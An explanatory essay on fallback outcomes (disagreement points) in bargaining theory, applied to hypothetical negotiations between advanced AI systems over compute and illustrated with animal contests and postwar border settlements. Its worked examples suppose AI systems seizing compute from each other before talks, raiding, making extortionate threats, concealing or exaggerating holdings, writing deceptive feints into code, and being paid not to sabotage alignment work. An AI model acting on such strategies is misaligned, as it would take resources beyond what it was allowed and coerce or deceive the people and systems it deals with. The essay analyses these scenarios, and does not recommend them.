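# Candidate fallback outcomes for negotiations between advanced AI systems

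## What a fallback outcome does in a bargain

In bargaining theory, a fallback outcome, which economists usually call the disagreement point, is the pair of payoffs that two parties get, or that a rule for dividing things assumes they get, if they reach no agreement. Either party can end the talks, so neither has a reason to accept less than it would have without a deal. The standard theory therefore measures each party's gain from an agreement relative to the fallback. For example, a worker with a year's savings may negotiate a higher wage than a worker with rent due on Friday, even for the same job with the same employer, because the first can better afford to turn the job down.

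Most of the theory concerns people, firms and states. But language-model agents already negotiate small contracts with each other in experiments, and some researchers expect far more capable AI systems to bargain over computing power, money and influence. Those systems would also need a fallback, and it could be defined in several ways. Current holdings are what each party controls when bargaining starts. The expected conflict outcome is each party's average payoff from open conflict, minus what it spends and loses fighting. A threat point is the outcome that results when each party chooses its no-deal action to improve its share of the deal. The non-interaction baseline is what each party would have had if the two had never affected one another. A designer-set default is a no-deal outcome that the people who build or deploy the systems fix in advance. The same bargaining formula can produce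 a different deal depending on which of these fallbacks is used.

### Nash's solution

The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash. Economists before him tended to think that the result of haggling between two people depended on their bargaining ability, a vague notion, as Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recount in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989). In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash instead assumed two highly rational people of equal skill who each know fully what the other wants, and worked out what deal they should expect.

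His description of their situation has only two parts, the set of payoff pairs they could reach by agreeing and the fallback. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a deal needs the consent of both parties, while either can bring about the fallback alone by refusing. The set of deals must include at least one that both prefer to the fallback, or they have no reason to bargain. It must also be convex, which in practice means that the parties may agree to choose between two deals by tossing a coin.

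Write a and b for what parties A and B get from a deal, and dA and dB for their fallback payoffs. The Nash solution is the deal, among those that leave neither party below its fallback, with the largest value of

(a − dA) × (b − dB)

The product follows from four conditions. First, the parties never choose a deal when another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Second, if the problem is the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff. Third, changing the units or zero point of one party's payoffs does not change the deal. Fourth, removing options the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal.

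The proof starts by rescaling each party's payoffs so that the fallback is at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1), which the condition about units allows. No available deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a gamble with a small chance of that deal and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1, which is impossible because (1, 1) has the largest product. So every available deal fits inside a bigger, symmetrical set whose upper edge is the line where payoffs add up to 2. In that bigger set, (1, 1) is the only outcome that satisfies the requirements of symmetry and no waste. The fourth condition ensures that (1, 1) remains the solution when the set is reduced to the deals that are actually available.

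The fourth condition is the one people dispute. In 1975, Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rival rule that takes account of the most each party could hope to get. Their rule also needs a fallback, because it defines that maximum as the most a party could get while the other side does no worse than it would with no deal.

Nash's worked example shows how easily a fallback can be assumed without being noticed. Bill and Jack have no money but can barter a few possessions. Bill's goods are worth 12 to him and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack, so those are the fallback payoffs. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, which raises the payoffs to 24 for Bill and 11 for Jack. (If they could also exchange money, and payoffs were roughly linear in it, each would make the same money profit.) The solution does not depend on how either of them got his goods.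 Nash could ignore that question because he restricted the paper to what he called the simpler case, in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Nobody can threaten, rob or fight anybody, so without a deal each keeps what is his. The candidate fallbacks differ once one party can act on the other without permission. Nash took up that case in 1953, with a model in which each side first chooses a threat.

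### Preferences have no zero

A bargaining theory needs the parties' preferences, but it cannot derive the fallback from them. A utility function, the numerical scale that economists use for preferences, represents which gambles a party would take over others. If u represents those preferences, so does au + b for any positive a and any b, which makes the scale's zero arbitrary. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise measure the same temperatures, and zero does not mean "no heat" on either scale.

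The multiplier a doesn't affect the result, because multiplying one party's gains by a constant doesn't change which outcome has the largest product. Subtracting the fallback removes the constant b, as Treutlein (2023) notes in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, a study of cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate. But this requires a fallback to be specified already, and a complete account of what A and B want doesn't specify what happens if they fail to agree. That has to come from facts about the world or from a stipulation: who owns what, who would win a fight, what happened earlier, where the boundaries between agents lie (the AI researcher Andrew Critch's suggestion), or a rule that a designer wrote down.

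A bargaining rule that ignores the fallback outcome can leave a player worse off than if it had never joined. One such rule puts everyone's utilities on a common statistical scale and maximises the sum. Treutlein gives a small example in which two players each have two actions. If each does what is best for itself, both score 0. The other three combinations give them (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). When both players' utilities are scaled to the same variance, (−1, 3) has the highest total, but the first player would do better by staying out, so a rational player would not join. Variance scaling is defensible as a voting method, since under certain assumptions of ignorance it gives every voter equal power. It seems right for a committee whose members cannot leave, but not for a bargain that players can refuse.

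What each party would get without a deal may depend on what is at stake, so the fallback need not be a single fixed point. In work on "agreement in the shadow of conflict", Sákovics and a co-author start from a function that links every set of possible deals to its own disagreement point. They reason that the parties settle in view of how a direct conflict would end.

A fallback also differs from an outside option, which is what a party could get by leaving for another partner. In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued, with experimental support, that an outside option affects the deal only if the party would really go elsewhere, and that it then sets a minimum for the party's share without moving the point from which both sides count their gains.

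### Two systems and 120 units of compute

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, can share 120 units of compute (processing capacity) if they agree. Each system's payoff is linear in compute, so the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first, and a fifty-fifty chance of 20 units is worth the same as 10 for certain. Moving a unit of compute from one system to the other therefore lowers one payoff by as much as it raises the other, and the Nash solution splits the surplus equally. The surplus is the total payoff from an agreement minus the sum of the fallback payoffs.

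A now holds 70 units and B holds 30. A seized 10 of its units from B, so if the two had never interacted, they would have 60 and 40. If they fight, the conflict destroys 40 of the 100 units and the winner takes the remaining 60. A wins with probability 0.4, so it can expect 24 units and B can expect 36. The designers of the two systems may also have set a default that gives each 40 units if talks fail.

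| Fallback | No-deal payoffs (A, B) | Surplus | Nash deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current holdings | 70, 30 | 20 | 80, 40 |
| Expected conflict outcome | 24, 36 | 60 | 54, 66 |
| Non-interaction baseline | 60, 40 | 20 | 70, 50 |
| Designer-set default | 40, 40 | 40 | 60, 60 |

The threat point has no row in the table because it depends on what harm each side could do and what that side would itself lose by doing it.

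A's share runs from 54 to 80 across the table. That is a spread of 26 units, more than the 20 that an agreement adds to what the two systems now hold, so the choice of fallback moves more compute than the decision to cooperate creates. A little algebra shows why. With 120 units to share, A gets

60 + (dA − dB) / 2

and B gets the rest. Only the difference between the fallback payoffs counts. If a conflict became so destructive that nothing survived it, both would fall back on zero and the deal would be 60 each, the same as under the designers' default, although the two situations could hardly be less alike. And a unit off B's fallback is worth half a unit to A, exactly as much as a unit added to A's own.

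A risk-averse bargainer gets less from the same fallback than a risk-neutral one. Linear payoffs simplify the arithmetic but leave out this effect. Kıbrıs gives the example of the European Union and a candidate country negotiating the tariff, between 0 and 1, that the candidate may charge on imports from the Union. No-deal payoffs are zero. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution is a tariff of one half. If the candidate is risk-averse, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution drops to one third. Whether AI systems would be risk-averse is an open question, which the compute example does not address.

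### Prediction or standard of fairness

Kıbrıs separates two uses of a bargaining rule. It can describe the deal that bargainers will reach, which is how Nash meant his, or it can recommend a good compromise, as an arbitrator would. A fallback can be read in the same two ways. On the predictive reading, it is what would happen if the talks broke down. On the normative reading, it is the baseline from which gains should be measured in a fair deal, whether or not it would ever occur.

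In the compute example, the two readings give different fallbacks. B holds 30 units but can expect 36 from a fight. If B is able to start one and cares only about its average payoff, failed talks lead to conflict, so it is false to predict that both sides would keep their current holdings of (70, 30). The predictive fallback is then (24, 36), and A ends up with 54 units, compared with the 70 it holds today. Someone who objects to A's earlier seizure may prefer the non-interaction baseline of (60, 40) as a standard, but it is a very poor forecast because A would have to return 10 units voluntarily after the talks had collapsed. The designers' default could serve as either a standard or a forecast, but it is a good forecast only if the designers can enforce it.

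The same confusion affects which deals look like gains. A gains from only one of the four deals relative to what it holds now, but both systems gain from all four relative to conflict. A gets at least 54, compared with 24 from conflict, and B gets at least 40, compared with 36. Fear of conflict therefore can't settle which deal they choose, but a shared standard of fairness might. Treutlein suggests that the Nash solution could work as a Schelling point, an answer on which parties converge because each expects the other to find it salient. If each system expected the other to reason from (60, 40), that standard would start to help predict which deal they reach, but only while that expectation lasted.

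Critics also object that the theory ignores everything about a negotiation except the set of possible payoffs and the fallback. Two negotiations that share both must have the same answer, however much they differ otherwise. For A and B, this means that the seizure of 10 units matters only if it changes the fallback, so moral arguments about the seizure can affect the answer only by changing each side's fallback payoff.

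### What AI systems might bargain over, and how

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) lists possible subjects of bargaining, including the division of compute among stakeholders, legal settlements, and payment to AI systems for their labour or for commitments not to sabotage alignment work. It also lists one with no close human parallel, the contents of the model spec (the document that sets out intended behaviour) for a successor that two parties train together.

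The model has two phases. In the bargaining phase, each system reports a demand and a policy for what it will do if talks fail, such as leaving the resource alone or starting a conflict. DiGiovanni calls these no-deal actions "outside options", a wider use of the term than the economists' one above. If the demands are compatible, the systems split the resource accordingly; otherwise, each carries out its policy. Suppose A demands 80 of the 120 units because it reasons from current holdings, and B demands 66 because it reasons from conflict. Their demands total 146, so each carries out the policy it reported. The fallback is therefore the result of two policies that the parties picked, whereas for Bill and Jack it was given as part of the problem.

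The systems choose their procedures in an earlier phase, before either knows exactly what procedure the other has committed to. During this phase, each may make commitments that the other can check, wait and learn more, or open and close the channels through which it would find out about the other's commitments. Each procedure is a program that takes information about the opposing program as input. In one simplified case, a system demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, it insists on at least half and fights if they disagree.

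Economists have had good reasons to be wary of binding commitments in human bargaining. If one bargainer could bind itself to hold out for some share, the other could do no better than bind itself to the remainder, so any split could be stable. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein follow Thomas Schelling in doubting that people can make such commitments. An opponent may dismiss a "final offer" as bluster unless carrying it out would be in the speaker's interest. When only threats that meet this condition count, and offers alternate rapidly between two equally patient parties, their model has a unique result, an equal split. With checkable commitments, a threat could count even if the system making it would rather not carry it out, and any split could again be stable.

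The evidence that software can condition its behavior on other software is mostly theoretical, with some recent experiments. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) traces the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 work, which showed that programs that can read each other's code can cooperate fully even in a single encounter. Early constructions were brittle because they required the two programs to match exactly. Later programs cooperate whenever they can prove that the other program will too.

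In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a program's behavior from its code. They gave a dozen models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten straight rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the class names masked and 84% of the time with every name in the code scrambled. Programs with random elements were harder to predict. Newer models may well do better, but answering a yes-or-no question about a short script is also easier than predicting how an advanced AI system will bargain. If the system's bargaining policy is in its neural weights, there is no such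 script to read. Readable code can also mislead. In a further experiment, agents instructed to deceive wrote feints into their programs, although they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

Binding agreements can also come from outside the agents. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), language-model agents playing a tile game agree before anyone moves on which tiles each will cover for the other, or promise up to 20 points on finishing. The contract is meant to address an agent's reluctance to rely on help that its partner could later withhold.

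DiGiovanni acknowledges that the two-phase model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information, and that it covers only two agents at a time. It also leaves out the choices of human developers, so it can't include a default set by a designer. The model drops the usual assumption that bargainers reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither would want to change alone. That seems wise, because systems that have to commit before they know what the other side has done can guess wrong.

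### Four tests

A fallback's usefulness to such systems depends partly on whether it is computable, meaning that a party can work it out with the information and time it has. Working out current holdings takes an inventory, while working out the conflict outcome takes an estimate of who would win, and a small error in that estimate can leave one party with a noticeably worse deal. If A's chance of victory is 0.5 rather than 0.4, the deal moves from (54, 66) to (60, 60).

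A fallback outcome also has to be verifiable, meaning that the other party can check it. Nash avoided this problem by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Without that knowledge, a party gains half a unit in the deal for every unit of fallback that it invents and the other believes. An AI system may not want to check, however. In DiGiovanni's account, a system might deliberately close its information channel so that its opponent gains nothing by committing early to a high demand.

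The remaining tests concern what happens once bargainers know that a given fallback will apply. One is whether the fallback invites extortion, which means winning a concession by threatening harm that the threatener would have no reason to do except to influence the other side. The formula for A's share shows why this is tempting. If A can arrange for failed talks to leave A one unit worse off and B three units worse off, A's share of the deal rises by one unit. As long as the parties agree, A never has to carry out the harm or bear its own loss.

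The other is whether adopting the fallback makes costly conflict more likely. It may reward seizures made before the talks begin. With current holdings as the fallback, the 10 units that A took from B raise A's share of the deal from 70 to 80, and B's loss is permanent. The fallback may also produce a deal that is worse for one side than fighting. B accepts 40 units in the example because it expects only 36 from a fight. If its chance of winning rose from 0.6 to 0.7, it would expect 42 and would rather fight than accept the deal that starts from current holdings.

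## Current holdings as the fallback

The obvious first candidate for a fallback is current holdings, meaning what each party controls when bargaining starts. Nash used them without comment in his barter example. In the compute example, they lead to a deal of 80 units for A and 40 for B.

The word "hold" has at least three meanings here. The plainest is physical control, where a party holds a unit of compute if it decides what runs on it. The second is recognised title, where others accept the unit as the party's own. Lawyers call these possession and property. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) explain in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law* that possession is a relationship between a person and an asset, while property is a relationship between people with regard to an asset. A thief, for example, has possession without property. The third meaning is what a party could keep if it walked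 away from the talks, which has to be forecast.

The deal depends on which meaning of "current holdings" the parties use. A physically controls 70 units, but if everyone still regards the 10 units it seized as B's, A has title to 60 and B to 40, and the deal is 70 and 50. Suppose instead that 10 of A's units run on electricity that B would cut off if there were no agreement. A could then keep only 60 units and B 30, and the deal would be 75 and 45. What each party could keep is the meaning that matters for predicting what they will do. Physical control is a good substitute only if nothing happens to the holdings after the talks collapse.

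### What keeps a fallback fixed

In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) asks what must be true for current holdings to serve as the fallback. The bargaining rules of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky both need a constant fallback, a pair of payoffs that stay the same whatever happens in the talks. Real fallbacks often change. If two people fail to reach a business deal, they would normally just go home, but if one of them makes an unacceptable threat, the other may have them arrested. What the threatener gets without a deal therefore depends on how they behaved in the talks. A fallback is constant only if something protects it. For many people, that protection is a home, together with norms against threatening people or interfering in their private lives.

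This leads Critch to boundaries, by which he means layers that physically or cognitively separate a living system from its environment, and whose existence is not just a matter of the system's own opinion. His examples include cell membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders. To find a fallback, he suggests asking whether a strong physical boundary already separates the parties. If one does, each can withdraw behind it and use what it has there. If not, a social convention may protect each party's boundary. Failing that, one can ask whether the parties would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew which position each would occupy. If they would have, Critch thinks they may in effect have agreed already.

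In the compute example, A's holdings need protection because B has 30 units and expects 36 from a fight. Even an imperfect defence could be enough. The winner of a fight ends up with 60 units, so if the defence cuts B's chance of winning from 0.6 to below 0.5, B expects less than 30 from fighting and does better by walking away. A has no reason to attack, because even certain victory would leave it with 60 units instead of 70. With that defence in place, both sides keep their current holdings of (70, 30) when the talks fail.

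The veil-of-ignorance question seems much weaker than the other two. A firewall can stop an intruder and breaking a norm can bring punishment, but an agreement that B would have made in other circumstances does not stop B from going after its 36 units. It would matter only to systems that already treat such agreements as binding. Critch presents this part of the post as research ideas, not established results. He also observes that wars consist almost entirely of violating existing boundaries and deciding on new ones. This is a problem for the proposal because the parties can't fall back on a boundary they are fighting over, though some borders and armistice lines have held.

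In the comments under the post, Jan Kulveit, another researcher, disputed its novelty, pointing to the neuroscientist Karl Friston and to a field that studies how living systems maintain themselves. Critch agreed about that work but replied that it had not reached economics or game theory. Vladimir Nesov suggested that if each party can affect what the other gets outside the talks, they will bargain over that as well. Each time a bargain fails, the conflict escalates and the parties bargain again from tighter, less comfortable boundaries. A and B might first fall back on (70, 30), then on some smaller set of servers that each can defend, and on open war only at the end. Critch did not address this in his replies. Nesov's picture is compatible with the argument, since a strong enough barrier would stop the escalation, but "the boundary" may not refer to a single fallback.

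The compute example assumes transferable payoffs, an assumption John Wentworth and Daniel Kokotajlo have debated. Wentworth thought it requires only that the parties have money or something like it, in amounts small enough that each party's payoff is roughly linear. Kokotajlo doubted that this covers the most important bargains, such as superintelligences deciding what to do with the universe's resources. Wentworth guessed that linearity for small changes might be enough, but he had not checked.

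### Why possession can settle a dispute

Where there is no wall, a shared habit may provide some of the same protection. *Spontaneous Order* (Sugden, 1989) describes an unwritten rule in a Yorkshire fishing village that, after a storm, whoever was first onto a stretch of shore after high tide could take the driftwood there. Sugden attributes conventions of this kind to "self-reinforcing expectations" (quoted in Crawford, 2022). Each person follows the rule because he expects the others to, and no authority has to enforce it.

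The usual model is the Hawk–Dove game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues developed in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle disputes without serious injury. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a display but retreats if the other animal fights. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10 through injury, so each averages −3. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 4 and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves share the prize and get 2 each.

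If the animals have no way to tell their roles apart, neither strategy can take over completely. Among Doves, a Hawk gets 4 where the others get 2. Among Hawks, a Dove gets 0 where the others average −3. Let p be the proportion of encounters in which an opponent plays Hawk. The average payoffs are then

Hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p)

Dove: 2(1 − p)

These are equal when p is 0.4, and both strategies then give an average payoff of 1.2. The animals would average 2 if they never fought. They lose the other 0.8 to injuries, because two Hawks meet in 16% of encounters and each of those fights lowers their combined payoff by 10.

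Suppose that one animal is already on the spot when the other arrives, and that both can see this. They can follow the rule "fight if you are the owner, yield if you are the intruder", which biologists call the Bourgeois strategy. An animal that is the owner half the time gets 4 in half its encounters and 0 in the rest, an average of 2, and neither animal gets hurt. Neither gains by breaking the rule alone, because an intruder that fights an owner averages −3 instead of 0, and an owner that offers to share gets 2 instead of 4. The rule relies only on both animals being able to see who was there first, so the owner need not be stronger or have any moral right to the prize.

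But the opposite rule, under which the owner yields and the intruder fights, also has a payoff of 2 and is also stable. Theorists have offered several reasons why animals and people prefer the first rule. If intruders always won, nobody would keep anything long enough to benefit from it. The economist Herbert Gintis pointed to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. An owner then loses more by giving the thing up than an intruder would gain by taking it, and so fights harder to keep it. An owner has also already put time and effort into settling in, and would have to do so again elsewhere. Nobody knows whether advanced AI systems would show an endowment effect, but a system that has moved its data and software onto a cluster would have to repeat that work if it were forced to leave.

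The convention is also less reliable in high-stakes bargains. It works in the example because the loss from an injury exceeds the value of the prize. If the prize rose from 4 to 12, an intruder would average 1 by fighting an owner, compared with 0 for retreating. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, note that always playing Hawk becomes the stable strategy when the prize is worth more than the loss from injury. They give the example of newly emerged honeybee queens, which fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. A possession rule is therefore likely to protect modest holdings better than holdings on which everything depends.

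The average of 2 also depends on taking turns as owner. An animal that is always the intruder gets 0, which is worse than the 1.2 it would average without a convention. The biologist Alan Grafen argued that such consistent losers eventually have no incentive to respect ownership, and called this the desperado effect. An AI system that starts with very little and expects to stay that way would be in a similar position.

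### Tests on butterflies and students

The biologist Nick Davies ran the best-known field test of the theory in the woods outside Oxford in the summer of 1976, and Sridhar (2018) interviewed him about it in *Revisiting Davies 1978*. Male speckled wood butterflies defend patches of sunlight on the forest floor, where they wait for females. Davies netted an owner, waited for another male to settle in the patch, and then released the owner. The newcomer won every time, even when it had held the patch for only a minute or two and the original owner had held it for several hours. To check that netting had not weakened the owners, Davies released some of them onto empty patches, which they quickly took back.

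Later work did not confirm the result. Leimar and McNamara report that when an owner left a patch of his own accord and another male moved in, the original owner typically recaptured it after an aerial contest. They also describe an experiment in a large outdoor cage, where males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it and were more likely to win. They conclude that owners usually win because they are better fighters or care more about winning. Davies told Sridhar that he had been too quick to see an arbitrary convention. He now thinks the intruders gave up because patches were plentiful and another would soon be free.

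Sunlit patches were still valuable to the male butterflies that held them. Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007), in *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, put virgin females in an enclosure with one sunlit patch, a resident male and a non-resident male. The residents got about twice as many matings as the non-residents.

However, in the field study *Do morphological and physiological characteristics of males of the dragonfly Macrothemis imitans*, residents won every dispute, and none of the physical traits the researchers measured predicted which males were residents. But the researchers had removed residents early in the territorial period, which may have hidden real differences. Owners clearly tend to win across the animal kingdom. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey of 100 papers that found 84 species in which owners win and only one in which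 intruders do. This count doesn't explain why owners win, because either a convention or an advantage in strength or motivation would produce it.

A laboratory experiment can remove differences in strength. Fabbri and colleagues had 474 participants, mostly university students, play Hawk–Dove for 30 rounds in groups of six, with a new random opponent from the group each round. The prize was 50 tokens and the cost of a fight was 100. In one version, a computer gave the tokens to one of the two players at random before they chose. In two others, players competed for them by positioning sliders on a screen or by searching for a hidden code. In two more, nobody held the tokens beforehand and each player had only a colour label, assigned at random in one and by the result of the code search in the other.

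In theory, any visible difference between players should be enough to establish a convention, but when colours were assigned at random, only one of 15 groups developed a clear one. When players held the tokens, owners fought more often than intruders, and the opposite rule, "intruder wins", never took hold. How players got their role also mattered. A colour won in the search led to more "owner wins" coordination than tokens received at random, so possession was neither necessary for that coordination nor the strongest influence on it.

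Random colours may have done badly partly because players got a new one each round. In another Hawk–Dove experiment, reported in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011), people played continuously for 120 seconds at a time. Play settled close to the mixed equilibrium when everyone was in one population. When the experimenters divided the same players into two populations, they moved towards an outcome in which one side fights and the other yields.

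How much of this carries over to AI systems is unclear. The students grew up with property law, as Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge, and may have applied its habits in the experiment. Language models trained on human writing could have picked up similar expectations, but two systems that bargain only once would have no chance to learn a convention from each other. More importantly for the compute example, no participant got the tokens by robbing the other player. Participants respected holdings that were given, found or earned, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would respect A's hold on the 10 units it seized.

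### Counting what an AI system holds

Current holdings are the easiest candidate to compute. A party that knows what it controls already knows its own half of the fallback, and does not need to estimate who would win a fight or what would have happened in a different history. This advantage applies mainly when holdings are defined as physical control. Working out what a party could keep after failed talks requires a forecast, and working out title requires an authority that both sides accept. Title is especially awkward for today's systems because companies own the chips, so A and B would hold nothing and the deal would be 60 each.

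Even physical control becomes unclear once holdings include more than hardware. If A copies the weights of a model that B trained, B still has the model but loses exclusive use of it, and an inventory would count the weights twice. Influence is even harder to measure. A system may have the trust of a company's managers or of millions of users, but that trust has no natural unit and may not survive the publicity of a failed negotiation. Control may also be temporary, as when A controls 70 units of rented compute today under a lease that ends tomorrow.

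It is easier to prove that one has something than that one doesn't. A can show that it has at least 70 units by finishing a calculation that would take too long with fewer, but this doesn't show that it has no more hidden elsewhere. In the compute example, however, hiding units doesn't help A. Suppose A conceals 10 of its 70 units and the gain from cooperation is still 20. The visible pool is then 110, the fallback is (60, 30), and A gets 70 from the deal. With the hidden 10 it has 80, the same as if it had hidden nothing. A would benefit from exaggerating its holdings, but a demonstration can expose that lie unless A has temporarily rented extra machines.

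### Seizing resources before the talks

Once both parties accept current holdings as the fallback, some forms of extortion stop working. A gains nothing by threatening to wreck B's servers if the talks fail, because the fallback depends on what B holds now, not on what A would do later. The weakness is that A can still gain by coercing B before the holdings are counted.

Taking 10 units from B raises A's share of the deal from 70 to 80. Half of the increase comes from the rise in A's own fallback and half from the fall in B's. Even if A had to use up 9 units to carry out the seizure, it would still end up one unit ahead. A can also gain without taking the units for itself. If it instead locks B out of 10 units that an agreement would release, the fallback goes from (60, 40) to (60, 30) while the total stays at 120, and A gets 75 instead of 70.

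B can reason the same way. Suppose each system spends 8 units on raids and defences, and their efforts cancel out. They arrive at the talks with 52 and 32 units, and the deal gives them 62 and 42. Both are 8 units worse off than if neither had tried. So a rule that protects whatever each side has when talks begin can lead both sides to waste resources fighting over holdings beforehand.

The natural reply is to fix a cut-off date and ignore any seizure after it. If the date falls before A's seizure, the fallback is (60, 40) and the deal is 70 and 50, so A has no incentive to take the units as long as both sides expect the rule to hold. But A still controls 70 units, the same number the deal offers it. If it had seized 11, it would hold 71 and prefer to walk away, assuming it could keep them. In this example, then, the cut-off is self-enforcing only against seizures of up to 10 units, half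 the surplus. For larger seizures, someone has to be able to make A give the units back.

Announcing a future cut-off date encourages systems to seize things before it arrives. A past date avoids this, but A will argue for a date after its seizure and B for one before it, and records may be poor. Whatever date they choose, earlier seizures still count, which is unacceptable to anyone who thinks that nobody should gain by harming others. If B builds 10 new units after the date, the rule also leaves them out of B's fallback, which gives B less reason to build them. The parties could make an exception for units that a system built or bought, but they would then need to agree on how each unit was acquired, which an inventory of current holdings does not show.

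## What territorial and postwar settlements show

Governments have faced the cut-off problem for centuries, because most wars end with armies somewhere other than where they began. Peace negotiators have mainly used three rules to decide which holdings count. Under the first, each side keeps what it holds when the fighting stops. Under the second, both sides return to their prewar lines. The third applies when an empire or a federation breaks up, and gives each new state the border it had as a colony or province. Lawyers call this third rule uti possidetis juris.

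The phrase "uti possidetis", meaning "as you possess", comes from Roman civil law, as the lawyer Frank Wooldridge notes. It was part of a magistrate's order that left land with its present holder while a court decided who owned it. The order did not protect a holder who had taken the land from the other party by force or in secret. Diplomats later borrowed the phrase for a rule without that exception, under which each army keeps what it has conquered.

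In the compute example, if the fallback is what each system now holds, the deal is the familiar 80 units for A and 40 for B. If it is what each held before A's seizure, the deal is 70 and 50. Inheritance can set the fallback only if the systems have a common past. If one company used to run both and last assigned 55 units to A and 45 to B, the deal is 65 and 55.

### The line where the fighting stops

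A rule that each side keeps the territory it holds takes little evidence to apply, since both armies know roughly where the front is. The harder part is choosing the date on which holdings are measured. If the line will be wherever the armies stand when their governments sign, both sides have a reason to keep fighting for territory until then. The Korean War is a good test because the negotiators tried both a fixed line and a moving one.

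Truce talks in the Korean War began in July 1951, a year after North Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel. The Chinese and North Korean delegates wanted that parallel, the pre-war line, as the boundary. The American-led United Nations Command held ground mostly north of it. The Command first asked for a line further north still, as compensation for giving up its advantage in the air and at sea, and later asked for the line of contact between the armies. On 27 November 1951 the delegates agreed to use the current line of contact, but only if they settled everything else within 30 days. Otherwise the boundary would be the line of contact at the time of signing.

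For those 30 days, new ground had no bargaining value, and the front went fairly quiet. Admiral Turner Joy, the chief United Nations delegate, later regretted the arrangement because it took the pressure off the other side and gave it time to dig in. The delegates then missed the deadline, mainly because they could not agree on whether to send prisoners home against their will. The war went on for another 19 months, with bloody battles over hills of little value, and close to half of all American casualties came after the talks started.

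In July 1953, with the armistice terms nearly complete, Chinese forces launched a large attack near Kumsong and pushed the front back several kilometres. They wanted to gain ground and to punish the South Korean army, because South Korea's president had just freed about 27,000 prisoners to try to stop the deal. The armistice of 27 July set the dividing line at the front as it then stood, and each side withdrew two kilometres from it. No peace treaty followed, but the line has held for more than seventy years.

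### Back to the pre-war line

A return to the pre-war line removes the incentive to capture territory. In the 1814 Treaty of Ghent, for example, Britain and the United States each promised to give back the places they had captured from the other. But the negotiators need to know when the war began, and the parties often disagree about that.

India and Pakistan disagreed about when their 1965 war began. India dated it from 5 August, when infiltrators from Pakistan entered Kashmir, and Pakistan from 6 September, when the Indian army crossed the international border towards Lahore. Under the Tashkent Declaration of January 1966, both armies went back to the positions they had held before 5 August. Going back to their positions before 6 September would not have reversed any changes from the August fighting in Kashmir.

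The pre-war rule also requires one side to give up land it holds. A winning side is usually unwilling to do this, so in practice an attacker may keep its gains if it wins and ask for the old line if it loses. If it can count on that, it risks at most its losses from the fighting. The rule deters an attack only if outsiders, or the victim's own army, can make a winning attacker give back the land it took.

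### Borders that an earlier ruler drew

The best-documented case of inherited borders is the International Court of Justice's *Frontier Dispute* (1986). Burkina Faso and Mali, both once part of French West Africa, asked five judges to draw the stretch of their frontier that they had failed to agree on. They also disagreed on the length of the whole frontier, which Burkina Faso put at 1,380 kilometres and Mali at 1,297. In December 1985, while the case was before the judges, they fought a five-day war over the disputed strip.

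The judges put legal title ahead of possession, so a village administered by one state would go to the other if the other held title to it. Evidence of who had run a place could confirm a title, help to interpret a vague one, or count by itself where no title existed. The judges compared the rule to a photograph taken at independence, which "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands". Any changes France had made to the boundary before then still stood, however arbitrary, and neither state could strengthen its claim by moving in afterwards.

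Choosing the date was easy. Burkina Faso proposed the days of independence in 1960 and Mali proposed two dates in early 1959, but they agreed that the boundary had not moved in between. Finding the boundary was much harder. France had abolished Upper Volta, the colony that became Burkina Faso, in 1932 and restored it in 1947 within its 1932 limits. The judges therefore had to work out where a line had run more than fifty years earlier, in a little-known region where most people were nomads.

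The judges had many maps, but nobody could find the ones they needed, which officials had attached to a letter and an order of 1935. One of the parties doubted that the order's maps had ever existed. The judges therefore treated maps as supporting evidence, except for a French survey map of 1958–60. That map would decide the matter where other evidence was missing or too vague, because its makers were neutral and had done their surveys shortly before independence. The surveyors had still struggled to draw the line because some villages named in the old texts had moved or disappeared, and they had filled it in by asking district heads and village chiefs.

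The judges were convinced that a pool called Soum lay on the frontier, but they had no colonial record showing whether the line passed to the north, to the south or through the middle. They divided the pool equally, reasoning that equality is generally the best form of fairness where no special circumstances apply. Nash's symmetry condition has the same effect in a bargain where nothing distinguishes the parties.

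An inherited border can be verified only as far as the archives go, and the judges admitted that they could not be sure they knew all the facts. The incomplete evidence was enough in this case because both governments had promised in advance to accept the result, and both kept that promise.

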